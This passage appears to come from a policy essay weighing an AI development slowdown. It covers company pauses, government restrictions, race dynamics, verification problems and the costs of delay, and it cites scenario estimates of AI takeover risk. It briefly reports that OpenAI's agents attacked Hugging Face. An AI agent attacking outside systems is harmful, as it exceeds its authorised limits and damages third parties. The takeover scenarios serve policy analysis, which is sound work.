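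The group prefers the risk limit in principle, though it admits that 1% is enormously high. American regulators allow aircraft a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

After METR's November report on Anthropic, some forecasters called for a pause rather than just a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues wanted an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano wanted companies to pause until alignment and security were in a much better state.

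### What companies and governments have done

OpenAI paused in September but still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring during the delay, and that they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is some evidence that even six weeks can be useful, though mainly for security rather than alignment. Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

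Anthropic also promised on 30 November to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable. It exempted alignment and security work.

Outsiders cannot check these delays. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. The post accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because the company's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

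The US government has restricted some releases but has refused to slow development. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. The advocacy group ARI says in its blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that the administration regularly prevents releases without specifying its criteria. These restrictions may do little to delay superintelligence, since a company can still use an unreleased model for its own research.

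The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September essay within two days, but President Trump did not. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins", along with a Chinese newspaper's complaint that Amodei was trying to hold back China's AI. Later that month the White House backed outside evaluators in a voluntary accord with AI companies and took steps towards a hotline with China for AI incidents, though neither measure limits how fast anyone develops AI.

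### What an extra year would buy

On the invented chances used earlier, alignment is 5% likely to be ready in 18 months and 25% likely in four years, so each year gained in between adds about 8 percentage points. A campaign with a 1% chance of winning a year's delay would then add 0.08 points on average, as much as an alignment team that raised the chance of success from 5% to 5.08%. Nobody can measure effects this small, but the comparison shows why a campaign that is unlikely to succeed can still do as much good as research, because a delay helps every alignment project at once.

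That assumes companies use the year for alignment. If they give alignment 5% of their computing power, it gets less in a year than it would in three months at 25%. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants to spend the time on alignment, better testing, understanding what happens inside models and fixing weak monitoring and test environments. Without a commitment to that work, companies could spend a year's pause improving their products.

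The timing of a delay also matters. The AI Futures Project argues that extra time is most valuable late in takeoff, when haste is most dangerous and AI can do much of the safety research. Suppose AI makes alignment research 1.5 times as fast now and ten times as fast once there are superhuman AI researchers. A one-year delay now would allow as much research as people working without AI could do in a year and a half, while the same delay later would allow ten years' worth.

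But the later delay is worth ten years only if people can trust the AI. Lifland and colleagues believe companies are not on track to align such a system, and if so, companies have a reason to stop just before building it. Amodei thinks current models already offer an "almost endless gold mine" of lessons about alignment, so a year spent at today's level would not be wasted. A government that waits for the ideal moment might also miss it, especially if takeoff lasts only a few months. I think the best plan is to build the tools for a slowdown now, use them before AI can take over AI research, and save most of the delay for the period when AI can help and people can still check it.

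Waiting periods between models would delay development at about the right time. Häggström (2026) criticizes Anthropic's 14-day promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposing that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei asked for. The actual delay would be shorter, because companies could keep improving AI with their older models during each wait. Häggström thinks slowing down is not enough and wants development to stop.

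### The objections

The most common objection is that rivals would carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among AI's builders that progress may soon have to slow, but that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whether or not the other slows down.

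An agreement to slow down may still be possible. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a race between two players, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one version, both players would rather pause but fear that the other will cheat, so reliable inspections could be enough for a deal. In another, the leader pauses and the other player sprints to catch up. That race ends only when the player behind comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting off that player's chips doesn't end it. Agreement gets harder as each side expects the winner to gain more, so a president hinders it by saying that the winner takes everything.

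The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from the outputs of American models and can steal American methods. Lifland and colleagues add that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the model itself. Racing would then do little to protect the American lead. In an illustration by the AI Futures Project, takeoff at full speed carries a 75% risk of an AI takeover. The United States can reduce this on its own while staying ahead of China, but only to about 40%. Reducing it further would probably take an agreement, and Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime with China the linchpin of the 2040 scenario.

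Such an agreement would need inspections that nobody has yet made work. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Inspectors would have to work inside the companies. Even in the United States, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. Technical researchers who want to help gain time could work on this problem, for instance by finding ways to check what a data centre is doing without revealing a company's secrets.

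Another objection is that chips would pile up during a pause and make the next jump in AI capabilities larger. If AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, its recent rate, it would be nearly 11 times as large after two years. A model trained on all of it could be far more capable than any that researchers had studied.

Regulators could avoid the jump by letting companies return to full speed gradually, but a fixed percentage limit would weaken as capacity grew. If a company now spends half its computing power on making AI more capable and a rule cuts this to 5%, then after two years of growth at the same rate, that 5% would be slightly more computing power than the half it spends now. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the government to measure capabilities and adjust the shares. Limits on computing power would also do less to stop somebody from discovering a method that needs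 much less of it.

A slowdown would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. Even if superintelligence would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than about three quarters of a percentage point, counting only people alive today. A slowdown would delay fewer benefits than this calculation assumes, because most of the proposals let companies keep selling their existing models. People who think the risk is tiny, or that a year would hardly change it, can still reasonably reject the delay.

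Finally, a false alarm could damage the credibility of the people who raise it. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI's November data have already strengthened critics who doubt a runaway intelligence explosion. If nothing dramatic happens in 2027, officials may ignore the next warning. Even when a warning of a 40% chance is accurate, the event won't happen six times out of ten, and few people will remember the percentage.

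This is a strong objection to an immediate pause, which would sacrifice about as much whether or not the alarm is true, but a weaker one to rules that depend on what AI can do. The AI Futures Project notes that its nine-month rule would matter most in a fast takeoff and much less if AI barely sped up research, so people who doubt an intelligence explosion could accept it without giving up much. The employees who signed the July letter risked even less credibility, since the tools they asked for would be useful at any date.

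### Whether forecasts change what people do

Forecasts that superintelligence will arrive soon could make people more cautious or make them race. In 2024, a commission advising the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead.

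*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces how such beliefs can help fulfil themselves. In 1993 the science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build superintelligent machines. If leaders are certain that somebody will build them, the only question left is who, so each has a reason to invest more and hurry, and their spending makes the machines more likely to be built.

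This is a historical and philosophical argument rather than a measurement. Confident talk is clearly not enough on its own. Fisher and Severini also mention the historian Henry Adams, who predicted in 1909 that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Anthropic is an example of how concern about AI can speed up its development. Its founders were worried about AI's risks and wanted to show that a company could build it carefully. Amodei accepts that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' safety practices but also accelerates progress. Other companies might have advanced almost as fast without Anthropic, so nobody can say how much it has accelerated progress.

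The evidence that early dates make people cautious is no stronger. In September, Amodei said he wanted to slow down because AI had already begun to advance much faster and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He also forecast that similar agents could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months, but he based that forecast on those events. Lifland and colleagues called for a pause after reading METR's measurements. Three years earlier, AI experts had issued a statement about the risk of extinction that gave no date, and within two weeks the UN Secretary-General had proposed ways to govern AI.

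Measurements and incidents therefore seem to have done more than forecast dates to make people cautious. How people respond to an early date may depend mostly on whether they are more afraid of the AI or of a rival getting it first. Forecasters can't control that, but they can avoid making the outcome sound inevitable. Lifland and colleagues stated their condition in the text of their November forecast, but in the headline they wrote only that the intelligence explosion "will happen in 2027 after all".
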